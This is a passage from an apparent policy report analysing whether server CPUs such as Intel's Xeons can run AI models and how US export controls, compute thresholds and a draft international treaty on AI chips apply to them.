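| Chip | Peak operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Rapids Xeon | 784 trillion at 8 bits | 6,272 | 0.6–0.8 TB/s |
| The same chip without AMX | 98 trillion at 8 bits | 784 | 0.6–0.8 TB/s |
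| LX2, the Chinese CPU in LineShine | 60 trillion at 64 bits | About 3,900 | 4 TB/s |
| H100 | 989.5 trillion at 16 bits | 15,832 | 3.4 TB/s |

The Xeon has a higher TPP than the LX2, but the LX2 is much better at generating text because it reads its memory at least five times as fast, and TPP doesn't account for memory bandwidth. BIS controls high-bandwidth memory separately, under paragraph 3A090.c, which covers memory sold by itself but not memory already packaged with a processor.

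TPP also overstates the usable performance of CPUs relative to GPUs. Meta's H100s sustained about 40% of their 16-bit peak in training, while Granite Rapids has a measured speed of only about 10% of its peak. A GPU would therefore do roughly four times as much useful arithmetic as a Xeon with the same TPP.

### Which CPUs are over the line

CSET reviewed more than 900 AI chip products and found 17 CPUs that appeared to meet the thresholds. Tesla's D1 and three versions of Tachyum's Prodigy might need a full licence, and 13 Xeons appeared to qualify for the expedited procedure. The Xeons were the only ordinary server CPUs among the 17, because Prodigy had not reached the market at the time and Tesla designed the D1 to train its own models. CSET could not find the die area of some chips, and it warns exporters not to use its table as legal advice.

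Intel released the Xeon 6980P a few weeks after that analysis. By CSET's method, using a boost clock, the new chip falls in the full-licence class rather than the expedited class. The next generation, Diamond Rapids, will have up to 256 cores. If each core does as much work per cycle at the same clock speed, the chip's TPP will be about 12,500, roughly four-fifths of an H100's. These chips support CSET's prediction that more CPUs would cross the threshold.

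Intel's own classification of these chips is harder to find. The company's public page of export metrics, last reviewed in September 2026, covers the Xeon 6 series but lists gigaflops and "adjusted peak performance" instead of TPP. Those older measures come from a 2006 international agreement. Adjusted peak performance counts 64-bit arithmetic, and AMX works with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, so adding a matrix unit to a Xeon does not change it.

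When a customer asked on Intel's forum about exporting an older chip, the Xeon D-2796TE, to China, an Intel moderator confirmed that its classification number was 5A992C, which covers mass-market products that contain encryption. That number alone does not carry the AI-chip licence requirements. If a processor in such a class also meets the 3A090 thresholds, its number gets the suffix ".z" and those requirements apply. A ".z" on a current Xeon would show that Intel considers it controlled, but the metrics page does not give classification numbers.

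Intel was clearly still selling Xeons in China in early 2026, since buyers there were waiting up to six months for them. Those sales don't show whether the export controls cover any Xeons, because smaller Xeons fall below every threshold and Intel could have sold some of the larger ones after notifying BIS.

BIS has had several chances to clarify the position of CPUs but does not appear to have done so. The version of 3A090 it published in February 2025, six months after CSET's analysis, still did not list CPUs. The November 2026 changes described by the National Law Review (2026) concern data centres, destinations and chip factories, not the types of chip covered.

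### Should BIS exempt CPUs?

The main argument against an exemption is that it would give China more computing power for AI. CSET expects that Chinese companies could run more models on the CPUs they bought. It also expects that they could move models from accelerators to CPUs and use the accelerators for training, where CPUs are a poor substitute.

The second effect depends on how many CPUs it takes to replace one accelerator. Based on theoretical limits, replacing 1,000 H100s that serve an 8-billion-parameter model would take 5,500 Xeons if each chip had one user, and 10,000 with large batches. The freed H100s could then train a similar model from scratch in 21 days. MLPerf results suggest that summarizing documents would require far more CPUs per accelerator, with one new NVIDIA GPU doing the work of 48 to 116 Xeons. For recommendation models, one GPU matched only about eight Xeons.

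A Chinese company that wanted to free up accelerators would therefore start by moving its ranking models to CPUs. It would need fewer CPUs than these figures suggest if its accelerators were weaker than the ones NVIDIA entered in MLPerf, but it would still have to buy thousands of server CPUs during a worldwide shortage.

One argument for an exemption is that the controls are easy to avoid. CSET expects Intel and AMD to respond by selling versions for China with the matrix or vector extensions switched off. Intel has already disabled a vector extension for other reasons, in its 2021 Alder Lake PC chips, first by changing the chips' internal software and later by physically cutting the extension off. NVIDIA made several slower GPUs for China after the 2022 controls.

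Without AMX, the TPP of the 128-core Xeon drops from 6,272 to 784, less than half the lowest threshold. The control would thus make Xeons worse for a busy commercial service, which would lose much of the chip's speed at reading prompts and serving large batches. It would hardly affect someone privately generating text for one user, because AMX barely helps at small batch sizes.

Buyers could also choose more chips with fewer cores each. A 64-core Xeon with AMX has a TPP of about 2,300 at 2.2 gigahertz, just under the 2,400 line, and would be uncontrolled if its dies were larger than about 720 square millimetres. Two of these Xeons have as many cores as the controlled chip and could serve about as many users.

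The other arguments for an exemption concern American companies. China provided 27% of Intel's revenue in 2023, though that covers all products, not only Xeons. CSET warns that even narrow limits could make Chinese companies fear losing access to American processors in general and turn to domestic suppliers such as Loongson, T-Head and HiSilicon. Those suppliers could then spend the extra income on better chips.

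The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024) makes a broader version of this argument. It argues that if controls cover only the very best chips, the market open to a rival may be too small to justify the huge investment needed to compete. Extending controls to cheaper, slower chips makes the protected market large enough to pay for that investment. The association adds that foreign buyers already avoid American parts for fear of future rules, even when current rules do not affect them.

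The association's members account for over 99% of the US chip industry's revenue, so it wants fewer controls. The mechanism is still plausible, and CPUs fit it well because almost every business buys them. It is much harder to tell how much of China's progress the controls have caused. The Chinese government had its own reasons to want domestic CPUs, and researchers were already training models on the LX2 by 2026.

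The association also proposed excluding chips that anyone can buy from a shop's stock and install themselves. This would exempt many CPUs, but shops sell gaming GPUs the same way. NVIDIA had to make a slower version of its RTX 4090 gaming card for China, and the exclusion would probably have let it sell the original there.

If BIS keeps export controls on CPUs, CSET recommends that it also consider the licensing of CPU designs. Most accelerators use instruction sets that their makers created, while CPU designers usually license instruction sets or whole cores from a company such as Arm. A Chinese company that could not buy a controlled CPU might license an instruction set or cores and build its own. Limits on licensing would not fully prevent this, since anyone may use the basic RISC-V instruction set for free.

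On balance, the case for controlling today's Xeons is weak. The rule is based on arithmetic performance, but the buyers it is most likely to affect can switch off the matrix unit, buy smaller chips or accept slower prompt processing. The case could become stronger if CPUs gain much more usable arithmetic performance, because matrix units would then matter to the large services that could free the most accelerators by moving work to CPUs.

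### Recognizing a controlled CPU at the factory

Export controls also apply to companies, such as TSMC, that manufacture chips for other companies. Without checks on these manufacturers, a Chinese company could design a controlled chip and order it from abroad. The manufacturer sees the design files but may not know how the customer will use the chip, so BIS gives it signs to look for.

When CSET wrote, a factory had to investigate further if a chip had both high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more than 50 billion transistors. Very few CPUs have HBM, so a powerful CPU could pass without further investigation. CSET asked BIS for a warning sign that did not depend on HBM.

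Under a January 2025 BIS rule, a factory must presume that any chip made with an advanced process is a controlled data-centre chip unless one of several conditions is met. An approved designer can state that the chip's TPP and density are below the limits. The factory or an approved packaging company can also confirm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, BIS planned to raise this limit to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

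A CPU no longer avoids scrutiny just because it lacks HBM. But transistor count is a poor guide to how well a CPU runs AI models. Standard cache memory uses six transistors per bit, so the 504 megabytes of cache in the Xeon 6980P use about 24 billion transistors, excluding the cores. A large server CPU can therefore exceed 30 billion transistors without a matrix unit. The factory then has to rely on the designer's own TPP figure, which again raises the problem of which clock speed to use.

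The rule of November 2026 tightened these checks for designers in China and several other countries. They can no longer clear a chip by its transistor count, and generally need BIS to approve or authorize them. Designers in Taiwan and many allied states have provisional "authorized" status. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) requires them to apply for full approval by December 31, 2026 to keep it. Israeli designers cannot use the provisional status, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

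### Arm, ByteDance and "limit everything"

In June 2026 Rene Haas, Arm's chief executive, told Reuters that blocking exports of CPUs for AI would be nearly impossible. He said regulators could set thresholds for GPU speed and memory bandwidth, but that CPUs are so widespread, and the ones meant for AI so hard to single out, that "they would have to limit everything".

Haas had an obvious interest in this view. On the same day, Arm announced that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese creator, would buy its AGI CPU. Reuters puts demand for the chip in fiscal years 2027 and 2028 at $2 billion. Tech Times gives a figure ten times as large, but the smaller one fits better with Arm's forecast of $15 billion a year by 2031. Losing a large Chinese customer would hurt a business of that size.

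The thresholds in 3A090 already cover some CPUs, though not most. CSET identified 17 that are covered without any special rule for CPUs, and BIS could make the coverage explicit by adding one entry to its list.

Haas has a stronger case if the aim is to stop companies from running models on CPUs. His own chip, the AGI CPU, has 136 cores. At 3 gigahertz, each core would have to perform about 490 8-bit operations per cycle for the chip to reach a TPP of 1,600, the lowest threshold. A core using Intel's AVX-512 vector instructions performs 256. A 136-core chip without matrix units would therefore probably be free to export, yet the AGI CPU would generate text for one user about as fast as the best Xeon 6900P, which exceeds the threshold.

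BIS could add a bandwidth threshold for CPUs. The threshold would have to be below 845 GB per second, the bandwidth of both chips, to cover them. Within a generation or two, it would also cover most new high-end server CPUs, including those that run databases and websites. Such a rule would be close to what Haas means by limiting everything.

ByteDance could not avoid the existing rule by installing chips outside China. Two days before Computex, the trade show where Haas spoke, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) clarified that exporters need a licence to sell covered chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the buyer is a branch elsewhere. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) adds that the requirement also covers products containing 3A090.a chips, which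 would include a server with a controlled Xeon. The licence requirement does not affect ByteDance's purchase if the AGI CPU is below the thresholds.

### Selling controlled chips to China in 2026

Until January 2026, BIS normally refused licences to export 3A090.a data-centre chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this policy with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. BIS chose the limits to include NVIDIA's H200. The Granite Rapids Xeon has 30% of the TPP limit and, with its fastest memory, 13% of the bandwidth limit.

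The seller still has to meet several conditions:

- Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States.
- Sales to China may not delay any American order or use factory capacity that American customers need.
- The buyer has to screen its own customers and prevent unauthorized remote use.
- An independent laboratory in the United States has to test a sample of the chips before export.

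Intel could not meet demand for Xeons in 2026, so if it needed a licence to export its biggest Xeons to China, it would struggle to meet the condition that it certify the exports delayed no American orders. NVIDIA has the same problem when its GPUs are scarce, but BIS wrote the condition with GPUs in mind, and a CPU shortage makes it stricter than BIS may have expected.

The policy also covers only exports from the United States, so a controlled Xeon that Intel shipped to China from another country would still face a presumption of denial. BIS describes the policy as applying to chips that were already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, and Diamond Rapids was not yet on sale. If BIS enforces that wording strictly, a Chinese company could have a better chance of buying an H200 than a new Xeon that is slower at almost every AI task.

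### Renting chips from abroad

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could often rent them in other countries. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. US agencies are investigating whether it also diverted chips to China.

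BIS published a rule against such arrangements on November 19, 2026. A company now needs a licence to export covered chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The limit applies to the combined TPP of all chips used for those companies, including chips at linked sites. Sellers must ask data centres about their customers, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign.

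The rule covers every chip in 3A090.a and 3A090.b, so whether it covers Xeons again depends on how their makers classify them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s exceed the limit. It would take 1,914 Xeons, with a TPP of 6,272 each, to exceed it.

At the sustained speeds used earlier, the 1,914 Xeons would do about a quarter as much arithmetic as the 758 H100s, and they would have roughly half the memory bandwidth. A TPP limit is therefore stricter for CPUs than for GPUs, if it applies to CPUs at all.

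Even so, it allows a substantial service. Lenovo estimates that a two-Xeon server can handle 33 to 43 conversations at once with an 8-billion-parameter model, so 950 servers could handle about 31,000 to 41,000. An operator that wanted more capacity could install Xeons below the 3A090 thresholds, whose export this rule does not restrict.

BIS now says that its 2023 controls already required a licence if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight quote BIS as advising companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. An exporter would need a licence to supply a data centre with 500 H100s if one Chinese customer was to use most of them, even though the data centre would be well below the 12 million TPP limit. The new rule does not cover chips in the United States because they have not been exported.

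The classification of Xeons also matters for trade in servers unrelated to AI. The rule adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will send chips on to China. American companies can avoid these requirements by reporting each shipment, including the chip's TPP and classification. If Intel's larger Xeons count as 3A090 chips, a Malaysian bank may need a licence to buy them for its accounting servers.

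Recommendation models have their own exemption. Computing power does not count towards the data-centre control if the customer uses it only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content. The operator has to file a report with BIS. Companies such as ByteDance, whose apps depend on choosing the next video, can therefore rent GPUs abroad for this purpose, which reduces their need to run recommendation models on CPUs.

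The exemption covers only systems "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for recommendations. Facebook used to train models on servers that were idle at night. A Chinese company that did the same with exempt GPUs, ranking videos by day and training a language model after midnight, would lose the exemption. BIS may find this difficult to detect, because the company could switch the same chips between the two jobs by changing only the software.

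## Governing AI through compute when models can run on CPUs

Export controls are only one way to govern AI through hardware. Researchers have also proposed international registers of chips, reports from cloud companies on large training runs, and chips that stop working unless a regulator renews their licence. Nearly all of these proposals cover accelerators but not CPUs.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why accelerators are an attractive target for governance. Anyone can copy a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model at almost no cost, and nobody can recall the copies. Chips are physical objects, and AI chips are also detectable, excludable (their owner can keep others from using them), quantifiable, and made by very few companies.

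### Do CPUs have the same properties?

Training a leading model takes so much hardware that it is hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 H100s draw over 25 megawatts, not counting storage or cooling. At the sustained speeds used earlier, 200,000 Xeons would do the same work, and the processors alone would draw 100 megawatts. Satellite images and electricity bills would therefore reveal a CPU cluster at least as easily as a GPU cluster. An inspector would have more trouble telling it from an ordinary cloud data centre, which is also full of CPUs. Inference doesn't need a cluster and can run on a private server that draws one kilowatt, less than a kettle.

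CPUs are excludable in the cloud, where the provider can close a customer's account, but the billions that people and companies already own are not. Denying a company new CPUs would also affect its website and payroll, so a government would need a much stronger reason to do it than to deny the company AI accelerators.

CPUs are easy to count, but counting them reveals little about how well they run models. TPP, the export-control measure, covers arithmetic but not memory bandwidth, and arithmetic is a poor guide to inference performance even for accelerators. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 index that rates chips on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

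CPUs differ least from AI chips in their supply chain. The most advanced CPUs come from the same few factories as AI chips, although more companies design them. But Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips were under 1% of all high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. A register of every high-end chip would be more than a hundred times as long as a register of AI chips, and most of the extra entries would be for chips in phones, PCs and servers that never run a large model.

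Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding non-AI chips and small amounts of computing from compute governance, to protect privacy and spare ordinary businesses. They also concede that it cannot reliably reach the hardware needed to run a few copies of a small model. The gap for CPUs is partly deliberate, and was reasonable while CPUs were nearly useless for advanced AI.

### Kirchner's case for and against a CPU comeback

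In 2022 the researcher Jan Kirchner questioned whether CPUs would stay useless for AI, challenging a claim in early CSET reports that AI chips are up to a thousand times as efficient. A thousandfold gap equals about 20 years of progress if efficiency doubles every two years. If the gap were that large, governments could ignore CPUs because no serious developer would use them. Kirchner replied that most leading researchers did use AI chips, but that this might be for convenience.

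His main example was SLIDE, a training program that Anshumali Shrivastava's research group published in 2019. In many neural networks, each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and outputs zero if the sum is negative. For any one input, a large share of the units may output zero. A GPU computes all of them anyway, because it is very good at large, regular multiplications. SLIDE is designed to skip the units that won't matter.

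SLIDE looks for the units likely to have large outputs using locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts lists of numbers into buckets so that similar lists usually land in the same bucket. It sorts the units by their weights, sorts each input in the same way, and computes only the units in the matching buckets, because a unit whose weights resemble the input is likely to have a large output. This replaces arithmetic with memory lookups, which suit a CPU. On a 44-core CPU, SLIDE trained a network 3.5 times as fast as standard software did on NVIDIA's V100 GPU. After further work with Intel, it was up to seven times as fast.

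Kirchner then asked what would follow if this worked for AI in general:

- A sevenfold speedup in training could bring advanced AI six or seven years closer.
- Existing supercomputers could train AI models. If the software carried over, Fugaku could repeat the training of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, in under a week.
- Intel would matter more to compute governance.
- People barred from buying AI chips could turn to the large second-hand market for CPUs.

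He thought it probably wouldn't work. Methods that overturn a whole field are rare, and few developers had adopted SLIDE, whereas the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had spread to almost every area of AI within three years. SLIDE needs networks in which few units are active, and many networks don't meet that condition. Nobody had shown that it would scale to very large systems. The comparison was also between a top-of-the-range CPU machine and a mid-range GPU machine, and the CPU machine was not cheaper.

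Kirchner was right about SLIDE, but the thousandfold gap between GPUs and CPUs no longer holds. A leading GPU now does the work of about five to just over a hundred large Xeons, depending on the job. Much of the change came from CPU matrix units, which speed up the regular multiplications that SLIDE tried to avoid.

The idea of skipping most of the network did succeed in mixture-of-experts models. These skip whole blocks of weights instead of single units, so GPUs benefit too. Kirchner's point about supercomputers has also held up, as Fugaku and LineShine show, though engineers had to rewrite much of the software. The second-hand market now matters more for running models than for training them. An old server with plenty of memory can run a large open-weight model slowly, even without a matrix unit.

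### Thresholds that count operations

Rules based on training compute apply to CPUs without change, because an operation counts the same on any chip. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reports that the EU AI Act places extra duties on models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and that California's SB 53 uses 10^26 FLOP together with a revenue test. A developer who ran 32,000 Xeons at their measured speed for 90 days, or LineShine for 75 days, would reach 10^25 FLOP and owe the same duties as one who used GPUs.

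The choice of hardware matters more for enforcement. An honest developer can use a threshold to see which rules apply, but a regulator needs other evidence, such as chip sales, to find a dishonest one. Sales of 32,000 Xeons would not stand out, because cloud companies buy far more than that for ordinary work.

Training-compute thresholds also become less effective over time. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, developers could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using under 10^25 about 15 months later. Someone who downloads a finished model and runs it on a CPU does no training, so a training threshold never applies to them.

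### A treaty that counts H100-equivalents

Other proposals would control the hardware directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. To enforce this, countries would move every cluster larger than 16 "H100-equivalents" into declared facilities, where inspectors could check what the chips are doing.

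The treaty covers more than GPUs. "AI chips" may include hardware designed for other purposes if people can effectively use it for AI. Scher and colleagues say there is no clear line between AI chips and others, so they count total computing capacity instead. They list "every supercomputer" as an example of a covered cluster. The limit for all the chips in a cluster is 16 H100-equivalents, each with a TPP of 15,824, for a total of 253,184. LineShine, at roughly 700 times the limit, clearly falls under the treaty.

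Smaller CPU clusters are harder to classify. The next table shows how many chips fit under the limit, using sustained arithmetic speeds and theoretical peak bandwidth.

| Chip | Number allowed | Operations per second | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 6.4 quadrillion | 54 TB/s |
| Xeon 6980P | 40 | 1.6 quadrillion | 25 TB/s |
| Xeon 6980P with AMX off | 322 | About 1.4 quadrillion | 198 TB/s |

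The limit works well against training. Forty Xeons would take about 20 years to reach 10^24 FLOP, compared with five years for 16 H100s. The limit restricts inference much less, because inference depends on memory bandwidth. An operator who permanently disabled the matrix units could own 322 Xeons, with almost four times the combined bandwidth of the 16 GPUs. With one user per chip, the Xeons could serve more people at once than the GPUs.

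The draft's memory threshold might close this gap. A cluster also counts if it has more than 1,280 GB of "accelerator memory", but the draft does not specify whether that includes the ordinary memory attached to a CPU. If it does, a single server with two terabytes of memory is covered. If it doesn't, a server with two of these Xeons counts as only 0.8 H100-equivalents, and one building could hold twenty such servers, each running its own copy of a model as large as Kimi K3, without anyone having to declare them.

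The definition is too broad for ordinary businesses. Forty-one of the largest Xeons exceed the limit, and they fit in 21 servers. A university or a bank with that many would have to house them in a declared facility. Its government would report their location and serial numbers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved one. The draft also calls for countries to keep AI chips apart from other computers, which is impossible when the same chip runs both a language model and payroll software. An annex could exempt CPUs below a certain speed, but then the 20 private servers would probably be exempt too.

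Scher and colleagues would let people keep running today's models, and they accept that nobody can recall weights that are already public. They would ban modifying these models only when it involves more than 10^23 FLOP of further training. Their plan depends on stopping development before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running. After that point, governments would have to control inference as well, which Scher and colleagues say would take "more invasive measures".

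Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research into better training methods, partly because of ordinary computers. They estimate that such research cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, so the cluster limit would have to shrink at the same rate to stay as strict. In under three and a half years, it would fall to the computing power of one Xeon 6980P. Epoch AI estimates a sixfold reduction each year, which would shorten that to about two years. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

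Controls built into chips have a similar limit, because they would not affect the CPUs already in use. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that hold a digital licence, which a regulator renews periodically. Location checks, which confirm that a chip is where its owner declared it to be, also need hardware support. Adding a remote off switch to new CPUs would be reckless, because hospitals and power companies rely on the same chips. Sastry and colleagues warn that attackers could abuse such a switch even in AI chips.

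### Cheap inference after release

Compute governance mostly assumes that training determines what a model can do. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, February 2025), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, challenges this. Reasoning models give better answers when they generate more text before answering, or when they make many attempts and choose the best. Ord's rough rule is that each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in training compute. By that rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which is below both legal thresholds, could use 10,000 times the usual inference and perform like one trained with nearly 10^27, which would be above both.

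Ord concluded that this "threatens to break" the use of training thresholds. In his more cautious October version, he writes that inference complicates the thresholds but does not necessarily make them obsolete, since the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training. He adds that existing techniques often stop helping after inference has grown by a few orders of magnitude.

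That qualification matters for the models that suit CPUs. The 8-billion-parameter example model took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, close to the figure in Ord's example. By his rule, using 10,000 times as much inference compute would make it as good as a model trained with 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than ten times what Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model. Such a small model seems unlikely to improve that much on most tasks.

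A CPU can handle the extra inference. Ten thousand times a 500-token answer is 5 million tokens. The Xeon would need at least 18 hours to generate them as one long chain of reasoning, not counting the slowdown from the growing KV cache, but it could generate them in about half an hour as thousands of separate attempts in large batches. An H100 could finish the separate attempts in about three minutes, but waiting half an hour instead hardly matters to someone with one important question.

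Ord argues that if performance depends on inference, stolen or open weights are less useful for running a large service, because the operator still has to pay for the computing. They may become more useful to someone who needs a few very good answers, for example about chemical or biological weapons. He also expects customer checks, data-centre monitoring and export controls to work less well, because inference can be spread over many small sites.

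Inference is getting cheaper as well. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a result that costs $10,000 today would cost between $100 and $400 in two years.

### How soon frontier performance reaches a home computer

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long it takes for models that run on a single gaming GPU to match the performance of the best models. It calculated the largest model that would fit on the best card of the time with 4-bit weights, which was about 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. It then fitted trend lines to the scores of the best open models of that size and to those of the best models of any kind, and measured the time between the two lines.

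| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (several tests combined) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.4 months |
| LMArena (users' preferences) | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) states as a policy implication that any frontier capability is likely to be "widely available and unrestricted in less than a year".

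The estimate is about GPUs, but some of the models in it run well on CPUs, so a desktop owner would not need a GPU to benefit from the trend. One is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 from July 2025 that has 31 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token. It scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point more than OpenAI's o1, a leading model released less than eight months earlier. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, it takes about 17 GB, which fits in a desktop with 32 GB of ordinary memory. Each token requires reading 1.6 GB, so a desktop with 90 GB per second of memory bandwidth can generate at most about 55 tokens per second.

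The true lag is probably longer. Epoch AI notes that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. The estimate is also more than a year old, and Mozilla's newer comparison shows models that fit on one GPU well behind the leader.

For open-weight models of any size, Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the lag had widened slightly since October 2025. In cybersecurity, where a capable model could do immediate damage, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the lag at six to seven months. A regulator who controls only the leading companies therefore has between four months and perhaps a year or two before similar abilities reach people outside those controls, depending on the task and on how much memory their computers have.

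### Slow copies and fast ones

Defenders of compute governance can reply that developers trained almost all of these models on accelerators, so a government that controls large training runs also controls which new models become available to run on CPUs. The exceptions, such as Fugaku-LLM, are small. Its training on CPUs took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, a thirtieth of the threshold for a ban in the MIRI draft. This is a strong argument for acting at the training stage, but controls on training don't affect models that are already public.

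Large services still need accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. Matching their arithmetic throughput would take about 20 million Xeons. Intel's data-centre revenue that quarter was $7.3 billion, enough to buy about 680,000 Xeons at $10,710 each. Even if all that revenue came from Xeons and customers used every one for AI, the chips would replace only about 3% of the TPUs Broadcom shipped. Demand for tokens is also growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI, so no large provider could move its main models to CPUs to escape regulation.

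The number of copies of a model that someone can run matters for only some harms. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a leading model can then run millions of copies of it. By contrast, a million desktops, each running the 8-billion-parameter model at 11 tokens per second, would together produce only about as much text as 440 H100s processing large batches. Someone who wanted to replace a large workforce or run thousands of fast cyberattacks would therefore want GPUs, and would have to buy or rent them from companies that a government can regulate.

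A person who wants one dangerous design can wait overnight for a slow computer to produce it. Sastry and colleagues make this point about biology, where a model might need only a handful of runs to produce something harmful, and other people could then copy the result. Slow hardware gives little protection against this kind of misuse, and neither a register of chips nor a limit on clusters would help.

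### What could cover CPU inference

Governments could require cloud companies to check the identity of customers who rent CPUs. Proposals for accelerators would check only the largest customers. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, would have applied to foreign customers who rented enough computing for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which Sastry and colleagues estimate would cost $100 million or more. Running a model costs far less. A server with two large Xeons has 256 cores, and checking every customer who rents that many would include a huge number of ordinary businesses.

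The checks would also reveal little, since a cloud company can see how many cores a customer uses but usually not what for. Inspecting the work itself would expose private data, and customers could block it by running the model in a secure enclave. Customer checks on CPUs could still help in narrow cases, such as when police already suspect someone. As a general way to detect dangerous inference, they would greatly reduce privacy for little benefit, and they would miss anyone who runs a model on their own computer.

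Duties on developers before they release a model's weights are more promising, because they apply before anyone chooses the hardware. Rules could require a developer to test whether the model gives dangerous help, and to withhold the weights if it does. Ord argues that such tests should assume users will have a large inference budget, and the EU's code of practice for advanced models already requires developers to take inference into account. The tests should also assume that users will retrain the model. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200.

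Restricting the release of open-weight models harms people who use them for good reasons, such as a hospital that wants to keep its records on site. Strict rules would also leave the best models in the hands of a few companies. And they work only where a government has authority over the developer. The best open-weight models come from China, so an American or European rule could limit domestic releases without changing much about what people can download. Delaying a release until defences are ready would do less harm than banning it, but a government would need to know which defences it was waiting for.

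Hardware rules could also use measured performance instead of chip type. A threshold of 3 TB per second of memory bandwidth would cover the H100, LineShine's LX2 and the CPUs in Microsoft's fastest memory-heavy servers, but not ordinary Xeons. That would be fairer than a list of GPUs, and it would stop a company from avoiding the rules by calling its chip a CPU. The threshold would not cover normal servers, and one low enough to cover them would also cover machines that run databases. Regulators would also have to raise the threshold regularly as server CPUs get faster memory.

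Regulators could instead set the threshold by what a model can do. Ord notes that the EU AI Act lets officials designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, while SB 53 has no such option. A capability threshold would cover a small but dangerous model that runs on a laptop. However, testing is slower, happens later and is easier to dispute than counting operations. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they use FLOP because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

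Sastry and colleagues also suggest using the computing power that governments can control to defend against misuse of the computing power they can't. Companies with the newest models could find and fix software flaws in the six or seven months before open-weight models catch up in cybersecurity. This needs no surveillance of CPUs, but it works only where defenders can act quickly. Scher and colleagues object that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, may take far fewer resources to carry out than to defend against. For those attacks, the decision to release a model's weights is probably a government's last chance to prevent misuse on CPUs.
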